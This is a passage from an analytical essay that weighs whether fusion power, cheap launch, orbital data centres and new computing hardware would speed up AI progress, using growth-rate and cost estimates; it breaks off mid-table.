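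Those growth rates are invented, but actual recent rates fall between them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, and AI hardware has become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Multiplying the growth in power by the growth in efficiency (2.3 × 1.4) gives about 3.2-fold growth in computing capacity a year, close to the reported 3.3.

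Even if the power supply stopped growing, compute could grow 1.4-fold a year as companies replaced old chips with more efficient ones. A shortage would have to slow power growth to about 1.4-fold a year to hold compute to twofold growth. For compute to grow fivefold with the same efficiency gains, power would have to grow about 3.6-fold a year, much faster than it has even at the largest sites. Growth at single sites may differ from growth across the industry, but the illustration's invented gap between 8 and 125 is probably too wide.

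### Whether power or chips are scarcer

The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Before connecting a plant or a large customer, grid operators have to model how it will change the flow of power and then upgrade any lines it would overload. They handle requests in order of arrival, so developers file speculative and duplicate requests to get a place in the queue, and later withdraw most of them.

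The queues are therefore a poor measure of real demand, but they are enormous. According to *Tekoälyn jättipanostukset törmäävät infrapulaan* (2026), an article on the Finnish investment site Salkunrakentaja, projects with 1,400 gigawatts of generating capacity were waiting at the end of 2024, more than the capacity of all the country's existing plants. In October 2025, the Texas queue included data centre projects totalling 143.5 gigawatts, while the record demand from all customers on the state's main grid was 85.9 gigawatts.

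Electrical equipment is also in short supply. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, says that buyers now wait four or five years for a transformer, up from 24 to 30 months. It adds that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. Salkunrakentaja cites a similar figure from an April 2026 Bloomberg report, so both figures may come from the same estimate.

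*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. McKinsey's *Powering AI* also describes a short-term power shortfall as likely. But on a January 2026 investor call quoted by Stratechery, C. C. Wei, the head of the chipmaker TSMC, said he had asked cloud companies about their power supply. They told him that they had begun work on power five or six years earlier and that the bottleneck was silicon from TSMC.

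In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that demand for the company's AI hardware still exceeded supply, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. Nvidia was trying to obtain more silicon wafers, substrates and advanced packaging, but she said land, power and buildings were also critical. That month, Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* argued that the main obstacles were now capital and politics, after smaller cloud companies had trouble borrowing and American voters turned against new data centres.

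Rental prices for older chips offer some evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports Kress saying that customers renewing rentals of Nvidia's Hopper processors had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. These chips are already installed and running, so the increase confirms that working compute is scarce. If power were the only shortage, owners would want to replace old chips with newer ones that do more per watt. Rising rents for Hoppers suggest that new chips are hard to get too. This is only a hint, since customers could have other reasons to renew, such as avoiding the trouble of moving.

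Epoch AI's emphasis on power as a constraint has varied. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes a study in which Epoch AI concluded that companies could probably get the chips and capital they needed but might run short of power by 2030. In December 2025, four Epoch AI researchers argued in an article that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

Companies are probably short of several things at once, and the scarcest varies by place and month. If so, more power would speed up AI only until chips ran short, which might happen quickly. Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity to run its data centres but has difficulty getting it to them. A fusion plant connected to the grid would wait in the same queue and need the same transformers as any other plant. It would avoid much of the delay only if developers built it next to a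 data centre without connecting either to the grid, which they can already do with gas plants.

### Where fusion stands in late 2026

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, which releases energy but requires temperatures far above that of the sun's core. Physicists measure progress by Q, the ratio of the energy fusion releases to the energy used to heat the fuel. Only one machine has achieved a Q above 1, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on the company blog of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS).

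That machine is the National Ignition Facility in California. In December 2022 its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules to a capsule of fuel, which released about 3, and by 2025 the best shots released more than 8. But Q leaves out most of the energy the facility uses, because the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. It also leaves out the losses in turning heat into electricity, which the facility doesn't attempt. A power company needs a device that produces more electricity than it consumes, and The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?* reported in April 2026 that none had done so.

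CFS hopes its SPARC machine in Massachusetts will be the next to pass a Q of 1. SPARC is a tokamak, which uses magnets to hold hot fuel inside a ring-shaped chamber. Its magnets use tape made from high-temperature superconductors, ceramics that surprised physicists in the 1980s. The company's marketing chief, Joe Paluska, said in the Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026) that SPARC was about 70% complete and would start up in 2027. By the end of July it was about 80% complete, according to POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*, but the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, had no update on the completion date.

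SPARC is a demonstration machine. ARC is meant to supply the grid, and CFS plans to build it in Virginia and have it running in the early 2030s. Google has agreed to buy half of its power, and the Italian energy company Eni will buy some too. In June Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics, which predict 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power and 400 megawatts of net electricity. These predictions come from simulations, and the company says it still needs some data from SPARC.

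Its competitor Helion has the earliest dates and has already missed one. In 2021 it expected Polaris, its current prototype, to produce more electricity than it uses as soon as 2024. Helion has since reduced the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", according to *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026). Polaris can meet that goal by turning some of its fusion energy into electricity, even if it consumes far more electricity than it produces. It has reached 150 million degrees Celsius, and Helion says a commercial plant needs 250 to 300 million.

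Helion also has a contract to supply Microsoft from a plant called Orion in Washington state. When the companies announced the deal in 2023, TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion* reported that the plant should be online by 2028 and produce at least 50 megawatts after a year of increasing output. Neuhauser found that Helion had since removed from its website a prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. On the site, Helion now promises only "initial operations" that year, without saying what they are. An executive said this summer that full power would not come until at least 2029 or 2030.

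Full power in 2029 would still match the original plan, which allowed a year to build up. The promise for 2028 has weakened more. The executive said the contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and to have begun operations by the end of that year, but it isn't clear whether it must be supplying electricity by then. Helion has to pay penalties if it is late. Microsoft says it is providing all the power for its data centres in the area itself, even if fusion doesn't work.

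Two physicists published papers this year that question whether Helion's approach can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel's ions probably couldn't stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's design requires. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy before the ions cool, and much more efficiently than past estimates suggest. Outsiders have difficulty judging this because Helion hasn't published peer-reviewed papers showing how its reactor works, according to *US company gets approval to build the world's first fusion power plant* (Paleja, 2026).

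The company has still attracted money and official approval. In June it obtained the state licences it needed to construct the building for Orion's generator, and it has a contract to connect the plant to the local grid. Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*, reported another $35 million of investment in September.

Even if every fusion machine worked on schedule, the first ones would meet only a small part of AI's demand for power. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, which is 600 times Orion's planned output. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that American AI data centres alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Supplying that would take 250 plants the size of ARC, and CFS doesn't expect to finish the first until after 2030.

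### Why a working reactor may not be a cheap one

Fusion needs very little fuel, so people often assume that its electricity would be almost free. But the owner of a plant also has to recover the cost of building it. Leaving out fuel, staff and repairs, each kilowatt-hour costs

(construction cost per kilowatt × yearly charge) / hours of full output per year

The yearly charge is the share of the construction cost that the owner must earn back each year, including the return that investors expect. Epoch AI uses 13% for data-centre buildings. At the same charge, a fusion plant running at full power for 80% of the year, or about 7,000 hours, would have to cost less than about $4,500 per kilowatt to build to match the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centres pay in Epoch AI's model. For the 400-megawatt ARC, that is about $1.8 billion. With cheaper finance and a longer plant life, the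 charge might be 8%, which would raise the limit to about $2.9 billion.

Meeting those limits would only match today's price, at which k in the cost formula is 1 and nothing is saved. To make electricity ten times cheaper, ARC would have to cost between about $180 million and $290 million. Investors have already put $4 billion into CFS. That money has also paid for research and for SPARC, so it isn't the price of a plant, but it gives some idea of how far the industry is from building one that cheaply.

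Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so even an independent cost estimate has to rely on assumptions about the design, the construction time and how often the machine will stop. The papers on ARC cover plasma physics, not price. Some features of the technology raise costs. ARC would need to produce 2.75 kilowatts of fusion power for every kilowatt it sold, because it loses energy in turning heat into electricity and uses some to run itself. In most designs, fast neutrons from the reaction also gradually damage the inside of the machine, so operators would have to shut it down to replace parts. A plant that ran for 40% of the year instead of 80% would have to charge twice as much per kilowatt-hour.

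Later fusion plants might be much cheaper than the first, as builders learn from their mistakes. But even if generation were free, customers on a grid would still pay for the wires. Works in Progress reports that in one Texas utility's area, regulated costs, which include the power lines, rose from 28% of the average household's bill in 2002 to 40% in 2025. Data centres pay different rates, but they use the same network.

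### What could relieve the shortage sooner

Electricity is a small share of a data centre's cost, so free power would save AI companies little, and they can also afford expensive power. If electricity is 7% of the cost and its price triples, the total rises by 14%. An owner with billions of dollars of idle chips would pay that to start a year earlier. So Ostrovsky thinks companies that can pay for chips will probably manage to pay for power too.

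Some have already done so with gas. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. Although on-site generation is also usually more expensive and less reliable than the grid, companies can order more of it now.

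Solar power has also grown much faster than anyone expects fusion to grow in its first decade. On the main Texas grid, maximum solar output rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 in September 2025. Over about the same period, batteries on that grid went from almost none to enough to supply 8.6 gigawatts. The increase in solar output equals the planned output of more than 60 ARC plants, though only when the sun is strong. Data centres need power all night, and most grid batteries run down after a few hours, so solar and batteries may work best alongside gas or a grid connection. Some companies, including Google, are also looking at solar-powered data centres in orbit.

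Data centres could also free up capacity without any new power plants. Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of the equipment sits idle most of the time. Ostrovsky reports an estimate that the American grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. He adds that if this were easy, they would already be doing it. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* attributes part of the difficulty to rules that let power producers earn money by cutting output when there is too much power, but give large customers no comparable incentive to cut demand when power is short.

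Fusion's effect on AI timelines should therefore be measured against a world that has these alternatives, not one in which the power supply stops growing. If gas, solar and more flexible demand meet most of the need by 2030, a fusion plant that starts up in 2032 will have little shortage left to relieve. Fusion would have more effect if local opposition, pollution rules or a lack of turbines held the alternatives back. In that case, it might not need to be cheap, because buyers who are short of power will pay well above the normal price.

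### Energy after machines replace labour

Cheap fusion could matter more after AI has begun to transform the economy than before. Hanson's argument against small sectors uses today's cost shares, in which labour dominates. If machines made labour very cheap, inputs that hadn't become cheaper would make up a larger share of costs.

In an invented economy, labour is 67% of costs, energy 5% and everything else 28%. If machines make labour a hundred times cheaper, total costs fall from 100 to about 34, and energy becomes 15% of them. Hanson thinks much of what people pay for capital is really past labour, so everything else might become cheaper too. If it becomes ten times cheaper, total costs fall to about 8.5, of which energy is 59%. Making energy ten times cheaper would then cut total costs by 53%, compared with 4.5% in the original economy.

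The example exaggerates the change, because cheap machine labour would also lower the cost of building power plants. But the machines themselves run on electricity. Ostrovsky cites modelling by Epoch AI in which AI drives very fast economic growth, and demand for compute and the power to run it could keep rising well beyond 2030. Energy supply might then limit how fast such an economy could grow, even if it had little effect on when the growth began. By then, however, AI systems might be doing most fusion research, and cheap fusion would be a result of the singularity instead of a breakthrough that came before it.

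## What new propulsion and cheap launch would change

"New propulsion" can mean a cheaper way to reach orbit or a faster way to travel through space. Cheaper launch could affect when transformative AI arrives, because companies now want to put data centres in orbit. Faster travel would hardly change the date, though it might matter a great deal afterwards.

### Reaching orbit and going further

A rocket speeds up by throwing material out behind it. Its gain in speed is

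exhaust speed × ln(mass when full / mass when empty)

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used the rocket equation to argue that liquid hydrogen and oxygen could drive a rocket fast enough to leave the Earth, while gunpowder could not. No rocket reached space until 41 years later, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026).

The exhaust of a good hydrogen-oxygen engine leaves at about 4.5 kilometres per second. To gain 9 kilometres per second, a rocket with such an engine has to weigh 7.4 times as much full as empty. In a nuclear thermal rocket, a reactor heats hydrogen, which leaves about twice as fast and cuts the ratio to 2.7. In a nuclear electric rocket, a reactor powers a thruster that expels charged particles several times faster still, but so few at a time that the spacecraft needs months to build up speed. A fusion drive would expel the hot products of a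 fusion reaction and could in theory beat both.

American engineers ran nuclear thermal engines on test stands in the 1960s, but nobody has flown one. Fusion drives are further off, since no fusion machine yet produces more electricity than it uses. Even a perfect new drive would do little for AI research, because reaching Mars in half the time wouldn't provide more chips or electricity. It also wouldn't make launch much cheaper, because electric thrusters are far too weak to lift a rocket off the ground, and a reactor could contaminate the launch site if the rocket failed.

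Launch is expensive largely because companies throw away some or all of each rocket. SpaceX and Blue Origin hope to lower the cost per kilogram by building bigger rockets, Starship and New Glenn, and reusing all or part of them (The Aerospace Corporation, 2026). SpaceX already reuses the boosters of its Falcon 9, which made 165 orbital launches in 2025. With Starship, it also wants to recover the upper stage.

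Starship first reached orbit in September 2026. On a flight in November, the upper stage circled the Earth 14 times and returned to Texas, where mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it. The booster ran low on fuel and was lost over the Gulf of Mexico, as International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports. SpaceX has now recovered both stages, but never from the same flight, and it has not yet shown that it can refurbish an upper stage cheaply and fly it again.

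The price of a launch depends heavily on how much of the rocket SpaceX can reuse. If it can't reuse all of Starship, a launch might cost as much as $100 million, or about $1,000 per kilogram, according to the satellite analyst Tim Farrar, quoted in *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* (2026). A Google team (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) estimated in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* that a planned larger Starship would cost SpaceX itself about $460 per kilogram with no reuse, $60 if every part flies ten times and $15 if every part flies a hundred times. They put the current Falcon 9 price at $3,600 per kilogram.

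### Sunlight, heat and radiation

The Google paper describes Suncatcher, a project to run the company's AI chips on fleets of solar-powered satellites. The satellites would orbit along the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. A panel there can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground at middle latitudes, and the satellites would need no grid connection.

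Getting rid of heat is harder. A data centre on Earth can use air or water to carry heat away, but a satellite can only radiate it. The power that each square metre of radiator gives off is

ε × η × σ × T⁴

where T is the radiator's temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant, ε measures how well the surface radiates, and η allows for whatever blocks its view of space. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, works out that a typical radiator at 350 kelvin (77°C) gives off about 650 watts per square metre. Slava Turyshev is a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In his main example, a satellite with one megawatt of computing needs 2,500 square metres of radiator and 5,640 square metres of solar panel. Because of the fourth power, running the radiator 10% hotter shrinks it by nearly a third, but the chips have to tolerate the heat.

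Engadget's *SpaceX gets FCC approval to deploy 1 million satellites* reports that the astrophysicist Adam Becker told the Associated Press that orbital data centres are "not going to happen", citing basic physical limits on radiating heat. Those limits determine how large and heavy a satellite must be, but they don't prevent it from working. SpaceX's design does look ambitious given these limits. According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, each satellite would have 110 square metres of double-sided radiator and a peak electrical power of 250 kilowatts. If that area counts only one side of the radiator, Turyshev's formula implies that the radiators would have to run at about 400 kelvin, the top of the range he considers, to shed the full 250 kilowatts.

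Energetic particles in space also damage chips and flip bits in their memory. Google's researchers tested one of the company's chips in a proton beam. They expected a dose of about 750 rads over a five-year mission. The memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, and nothing failed permanently even at 15,000. Silent errors were more common, occurring about once per 17 rads, or nine times a year for each chip in orbit. That rate may be tolerable for answering users' questions. But a cluster of 10,000 chips training one model would have a silent error about every six minutes, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs more study.

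Training also requires chips to exchange data very quickly. Google proposes flying 81 satellites in a cluster two kilometres across, linked by lasers, but nobody has yet flown a formation like this. The links would need to carry about 10,000 gigabits per second, and a laboratory version has sent 800 each way over a short distance.

Delay is a smaller problem, because light takes only about two milliseconds to travel 650 kilometres. The capacity of the link to the ground could matter more. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, reports that a 70-billion-parameter model saving a terabyte of data every hour during training would need more than seven times the link capacity Turyshev allows for each megawatt. But a terabyte an hour averages only about 2.2 gigabits per second, slightly above the allowance of 2, and the operator could store most of the data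 in orbit. Limited link capacity would affect services that constantly exchange data with people on the ground more than long training runs.

### What a kilowatt in orbit costs

The launch cost per kilowatt of computing is the satellite's mass per kilowatt multiplied by the launch price per kilogram. Turyshev puts the mass at 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms and the Falcon 9 price of $3,600 per kilogram, launch costs $144,000 per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, the threshold in Google's analysis, it costs $8,000.

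PJ Media's *Waste Not, Want Not* (2026) repeats a SpaceX enthusiast's estimate that the chips for one gigawatt cost $30 billion to $50 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At today's launch prices, launch would therefore cost about three to five times as much as the chips, and at the threshold it would cost 16 to 27% as much.

The satellites' mass is as uncertain as the price. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses a much lower figure of 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt, based on a claim by SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk.

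| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt at 10 kg (Musk) | Launch cost per kilowatt at 40 kg (Turyshev) |
|---|---|---|
| $3,600 (Falcon 9) | $36,000 | $144,000 |
| $1,000 (Starship without full reuse) | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| $200 (Google's threshold) | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| $100 (hoped for with Starship) | $1,000 | $4,000 |

SpaceX and others often cite $200 per kilogram as the price at which launch could stop being the main cost holding back ambitious space projects. Google's researchers calculated that launch could then cost roughly as much as a data centre's electricity. They based this on a Starlink communications satellite, which weighs about 20 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power. Launching it at that price costs about $810 per kilowatt a year when spread over five years, while American data centres spend $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt a year on power. But the comparison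 makes orbital power look cheaper than it is, because a utility's price includes the cost of building the power station, while Google's figure leaves out the cost of building the satellite.

Turyshev includes the cost of the satellite. He assumes that infrastructure for a data centre on Earth costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match that, an orbital data centre weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. If launch costs $200 per kilogram, that leaves $50 to $800 per kilogram to build the spacecraft. The low end is only two or three times the price per kilogram of a new car.

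The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that a one-gigawatt orbital data centre would cost $170 billion, three times as much as one on Earth, with about $100 billion of it for launch and satellites. Mint's *SpaceX’s $2.9 trillion value is built on AI data centers* reports the consultancy's conclusion that orbit would become competitive if launch costs fell by 70%. This is hard to reconcile with the cost estimate, because even free launch and free satellites would leave a bill of $70 billion, compared with about $57 billion on Earth. Saving roughly $590 million a year on electricity would take over twenty years to cover the $13 billion difference, so Wood Mackenzie must be counting other savings or using "competitive" loosely.

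According to Tomaswick, Turyshev's latest analysis finds that orbital data centres would still cost 19 to 29% more than terrestrial ones with launch at $100 per kilogram. They would break even only if electricity on Earth cost about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, around three times what data centres usually pay. Part of the reason is that operators would have to send up new processors about every four years. Keeping the solar panels and replacing only the computers would cut the cargo by 43% but the cost of each calculation by only 10%, because the new chips are so expensive.

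A company that can't get a power connection might pay an extra 19 to 29% for computing in orbit, as some already pay more for gas turbines. So the important questions for AI timelines are how much capacity orbital data centers could add and how soon.

### How much orbit could add, and when

In November 2026 the FCC, America's communications regulator, gave SpaceX permission to launch up to a million satellites for Starmind, its orbital data centre. Each satellite would carry 72 Nvidia processors. Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse, and objections included the risk of collisions and debris (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026).

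Musk says launches will begin in 2027, but the company's share prospectus gives 2028 as the earliest date (Fortune, 2026). The licence doesn't require a working satellite until November 2033. In the prospectus, the company also warned investors that Starship delays could hold up orbital computing (Via Satellite, *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials*, 2026).

SpaceX is an interested party because it would build the satellites, launch them and, since its merger with the AI company xAI in February 2026, use the computers. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists, as one of its sources of market data, an article by the chief executive of Starcloud, a start-up that also wants to build data centres in orbit. Owning the rockets does give SpaceX a real advantage, because it pays the cost of a launch rather than the market price.

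Google's researchers calculate that the launch price could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if its past trend continues, though they don't offer this as a forecast. SpaceX's prices have historically fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. At that rate, cutting the price from the Falcon Heavy's $1,800 to $200 would require the total to grow from 400 tonnes to about 370,000, or some 180 Starship launches a year for a decade. SpaceX has put roughly 7,400 tonnes into orbit since 2023, which should have brought the price down to about $700 on this trend, but Turyshev's figures imply that Falcon 9 customers still pay around $3,400. SpaceX's costs may have fallen further than its prices, since a company with few competitors doesn't have to pass on its savings.

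Launch capacity is the tighter limit. PJ Media reports that SpaceX wants permission for up to 456 Starship launches a year from its Texas site. At 100 tonnes each, they could carry 45,600 tonnes a year, enough for 1.1 gigawatts of new computing at Turyshev's estimate of mass per gigawatt, or 4.6 gigawatts at Musk's. Turyshev also estimates that one gigawatt in orbit needs 12,000 tonnes of replacement computers a year. At that rate, 456 launches a year could sustain no more than about 4 gigawatts, because replacements would then use every launch.

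American AI data centres may need 100 gigawatts of power by 2030. Adding 4 gigawatts from satellites would increase computing capacity by 4%, which would bring progress forward by about 12 days if capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as it has at the largest sites. The satellites would also come too late to affect a forecast of an Automated Coder in 2028.

The effect could be larger for forecasts around 2050. A million satellites at 250 kilowatts each would supply up to 250 gigawatts, and the licence allows launches until 2040. If local opposition and slow grids had limited data centres on the ground to 100 gigawatts, and their computing capacity grew only 1.4-fold a year as chips became more efficient, the constellation would multiply total capacity by 3.5 and save almost four years. But it would need between 25,000 and 100,000 Starship flights, depending on which estimate of the satellites' mass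 is right, and far more chips than anyone can make today.

### Space after a singularity

Access to space would matter more once an economy had begun to grow very fast. The Sun puts out more than 100 trillion times as much power as humanity generates as electricity, but the sunlight that reaches the Earth is only about 45,000 times that electricity output, or between 15 and 16 doublings. Robin Hanson's growth eras imply a future economy that doubles every three weeks to three months. If its energy use grew at the same rate, within one to four years it would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growth on Earth would probably have to slow much earlier, because people need some of the land and the waste heat would warm the climate. To keep growing, the economy would have to collect energy in space.

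Inventing cheap launch or fast propulsion before transformative AI matters less if AI could invent them soon afterwards. Ajeya Cotra expects that a large population of superhuman AI systems would probably have spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light within a year or two. If so, having better rockets beforehand would save very little time. Epoch AI doubts that anyone knows how quickly AI could develop such technologies, because forecasters have studied how capable AI might become but have hardly studied how difficult particular technologies are to build. It found only one public attempt to combine the two questions, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could double in weeks.

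Having a fleet of rockets might matter more than knowing how to build one, because even very capable AI would need time to build launch sites and factories. Whoever already had them would start ahead. SpaceX says it has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023. If it kept that share until machines began expanding into space, the company and the government that licenses it would have unusual influence over who took part. Cheap launch could therefore affect the balance of power after a singularity even if it brought the date forward by only two weeks.

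A country that could launch cheaply could put up more sensors and communications satellites than its rivals, and replace them faster after an attack. It might also keep some of its AI computers in orbit, where no army could seize them, although satellites are easy to find because they follow predictable paths. This military advantage could indirectly affect the date of the singularity if it set off a race that made governments spend more on AI, or a war that destroyed chip factories. Nobody knows whether the overall effect would be to bring the date forward or delay it.

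Settlements beyond Earth depend on faster propulsion as well as cheap launch. A self-sufficient colony might survive a catastrophe on Earth, but it would give little protection against a hostile AI that could build its own spacecraft. On longer journeys, speed determines how far a civilization can spread. Armstrong and Sandberg took a 1980s design for a self-replicating probe, added a procedure for dismantling planets, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonize the whole reachable universe. None of this helps predict when AI will surpass people, but it greatly changes how much might follow if it does.

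### An old idea with a new customer

Orbital computing was foreseeable, since it builds on the old idea of collecting solar power in space. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues trace that idea to a short story Isaac Asimov published in 1941, and engineers have proposed versions of it ever since. High launch costs and the difficulty of sending the power down to Earth held it back. Computing in orbit avoids the second problem because the satellite uses the electricity on board and sends down only data.

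Someone listing possible breakthroughs in 2000 could therefore have included large solar-powered satellites and reasonably given them little weight. The demand for them was the surprise. Without companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on a single data centre, there would be little reason to put one in orbit, even at a launch price of $200 per kilogram. So far, AI has done more to speed up the development of these satellites than they have done to speed up AI.

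## Breakthroughs in computing, AI methods and human intelligence

A breakthrough in computing, AI methods or human intelligence should move a forecast more than a breakthrough in energy or propulsion, because it would directly affect the compute, software and research labour that drive progress in Thomas Kwa's model. Cheaper chips would provide more compute, new training methods would make the software more efficient, and smarter researchers would do more in the same hours. Brain science could also produce a superhuman intelligence by another route, such as running a copy of a human mind on a fast computer.

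### A chip with ten times the compute per dollar

Suppose someone invents a chip that gives ten times as much compute per dollar. The compute that goes into training the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI companies that kept their budgets the same would therefore get ahead of the trend by

ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years

That is more than thirty times the gain from free electricity. If compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, as in Kwa's model, the chip would equal 2.4 years of growth.

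These figures assume that companies can buy as many of the new chips as they want. If the chips took only 5% of spending at first, total compute would rise by a factor of 0.95 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45, equivalent to about twelve weeks of ordinary growth. The figures also assume that everything else in a data centre gets cheaper at the same rate. If chips are two thirds of the cost and other costs stay the same, the same budget buys 2.5 times as much compute, equivalent to about seven months of growth. If the new chips were cheaper but no more energy-efficient, ten times the compute would also need ten times the electricity.

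Forecasts that extend a trend in compute already include some improvement in chips. AI hardware has become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and at that pace a tenfold improvement takes about seven years. A sudden tenfold jump would therefore be too small for the AI Impacts list of discontinuities, which only includes jumps equal to at least ten years of progress and also leaves out AlexNet. A tenfold jump in efficiency could still change a forecast by more than most of the jumps on the list.

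### What the new machines can speed up

Kokotajlo included optical, neuromorphic and quantum computing among the ways hardware might improve before advanced AI. Whether they would help depends on what training involves, which is mostly multiplying large matrices of numbers, comparing the result with the right answer, and adjusting each number slightly to reduce the error. The computer also has to keep moving those numbers between memory and the processor.

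Optical computers speed up matrix multiplication. They represent numbers as the brightness of light beams, multiply by dimming each beam a set amount, and add up the results at a detector. The multiplication uses little energy, but converting the results back into digital signals offsets some of the saving, and the numbers are still stored in electronic memory. In April 2025, *Nature* published results from two companies, Lightmatter and Lightelligence. Lightmatter's processor ran standard image and language models almost as accurately as a digital chip. Training is harder on these machines because it depends on many tiny corrections that noise can drown out. Light may help sooner by carrying data between ordinary chips, and Nvidia announced network switches with built-in optical links in 2025.

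Neuromorphic chips work more like a brain, in which most neurons are silent at any moment. Their circuits use energy mainly when they fire, so they save the most energy on tasks such as monitoring a camera feed for occasional movement. AI training keeps most of a chip busy, which removes much of this advantage. In 2025 researchers redesigned a small language model to avoid ordinary matrix multiplication and ran it on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. They reported up to three times the speed and half the energy use of a conventional model on a small graphics processor. The model had 370 million parameters, a tiny fraction of what leading models have, and the chip only ran the model, which takes much less computation than training it.

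A superconducting computer does ordinary digital arithmetic, so it could in principle train today's models. Its circuits have no electrical resistance and use very little energy to switch, but they must be kept at about 4 kelvin. Moving one watt of heat from that temperature to room temperature, about 300 kelvin, takes at least (300 − 4) / 4 = 74 watts, and several hundred in practice. Superconducting memory is also bulky. Snowcap Compute, a start-up that raised $23 million in 2025, claimed that its chips would do about 25 times as much work per watt as the best existing ones, even counting the power used for cooling. This was a design target, and the company didn't expect its first basic chip until the end of 2026. Because electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost, better efficiency would help mainly where power is scarce.

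Quantum computers offer enormous speed-ups for a few problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, but nobody has shown a comparable speed-up for training a large neural network. Loading a trillion ordinary numbers into a quantum computer generally takes about a trillion steps, which can cancel the time saved by the calculation. In October 2025 Google reported that its Willow chip had run an algorithm 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer could. The algorithm measures how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system, so the result concerns physics more than AI. Better simulations might eventually lead to better chip materials, but this would be a slow way to speed up AI.

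The chip market also suggests that none of these machines is a practical replacement yet. Customers would be unlikely to pay extra to keep renting Nvidia's old Hopper processors if they could get an alternative at a tenth of the price. A laboratory might still have a promising design that buyers don't know about.

### How fast AI methods improve

A better AI method can spread much faster than a better chip because it runs on computers that companies already own. Forecasters usually count it as a gain in software efficiency. If a new method reaches the same level of ability with a tenth of the compute, they treat it as a tenfold increase in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency.

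This also changes how much time the hypothetical chip would save. The 1.4-year figure applies to the compute trend alone, but AI's abilities also depend on software. If compute grows fivefold each year and software efficiency triples, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and a tenfold gain in either saves about ten months. If software efficiency grows tenfold each year, the same gain saves only about seven months.

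The true rate of algorithmic progress in AI is unknown. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates it at about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of ability and estimates how the compute needed to reach a given level has fallen. The same paper also compares models directly, which gives rates from 2× to 400× a year, though the researchers consider that method quite unreliable. Apart from that range, the highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the evidence and gives his own guess, with an 80% range.

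| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
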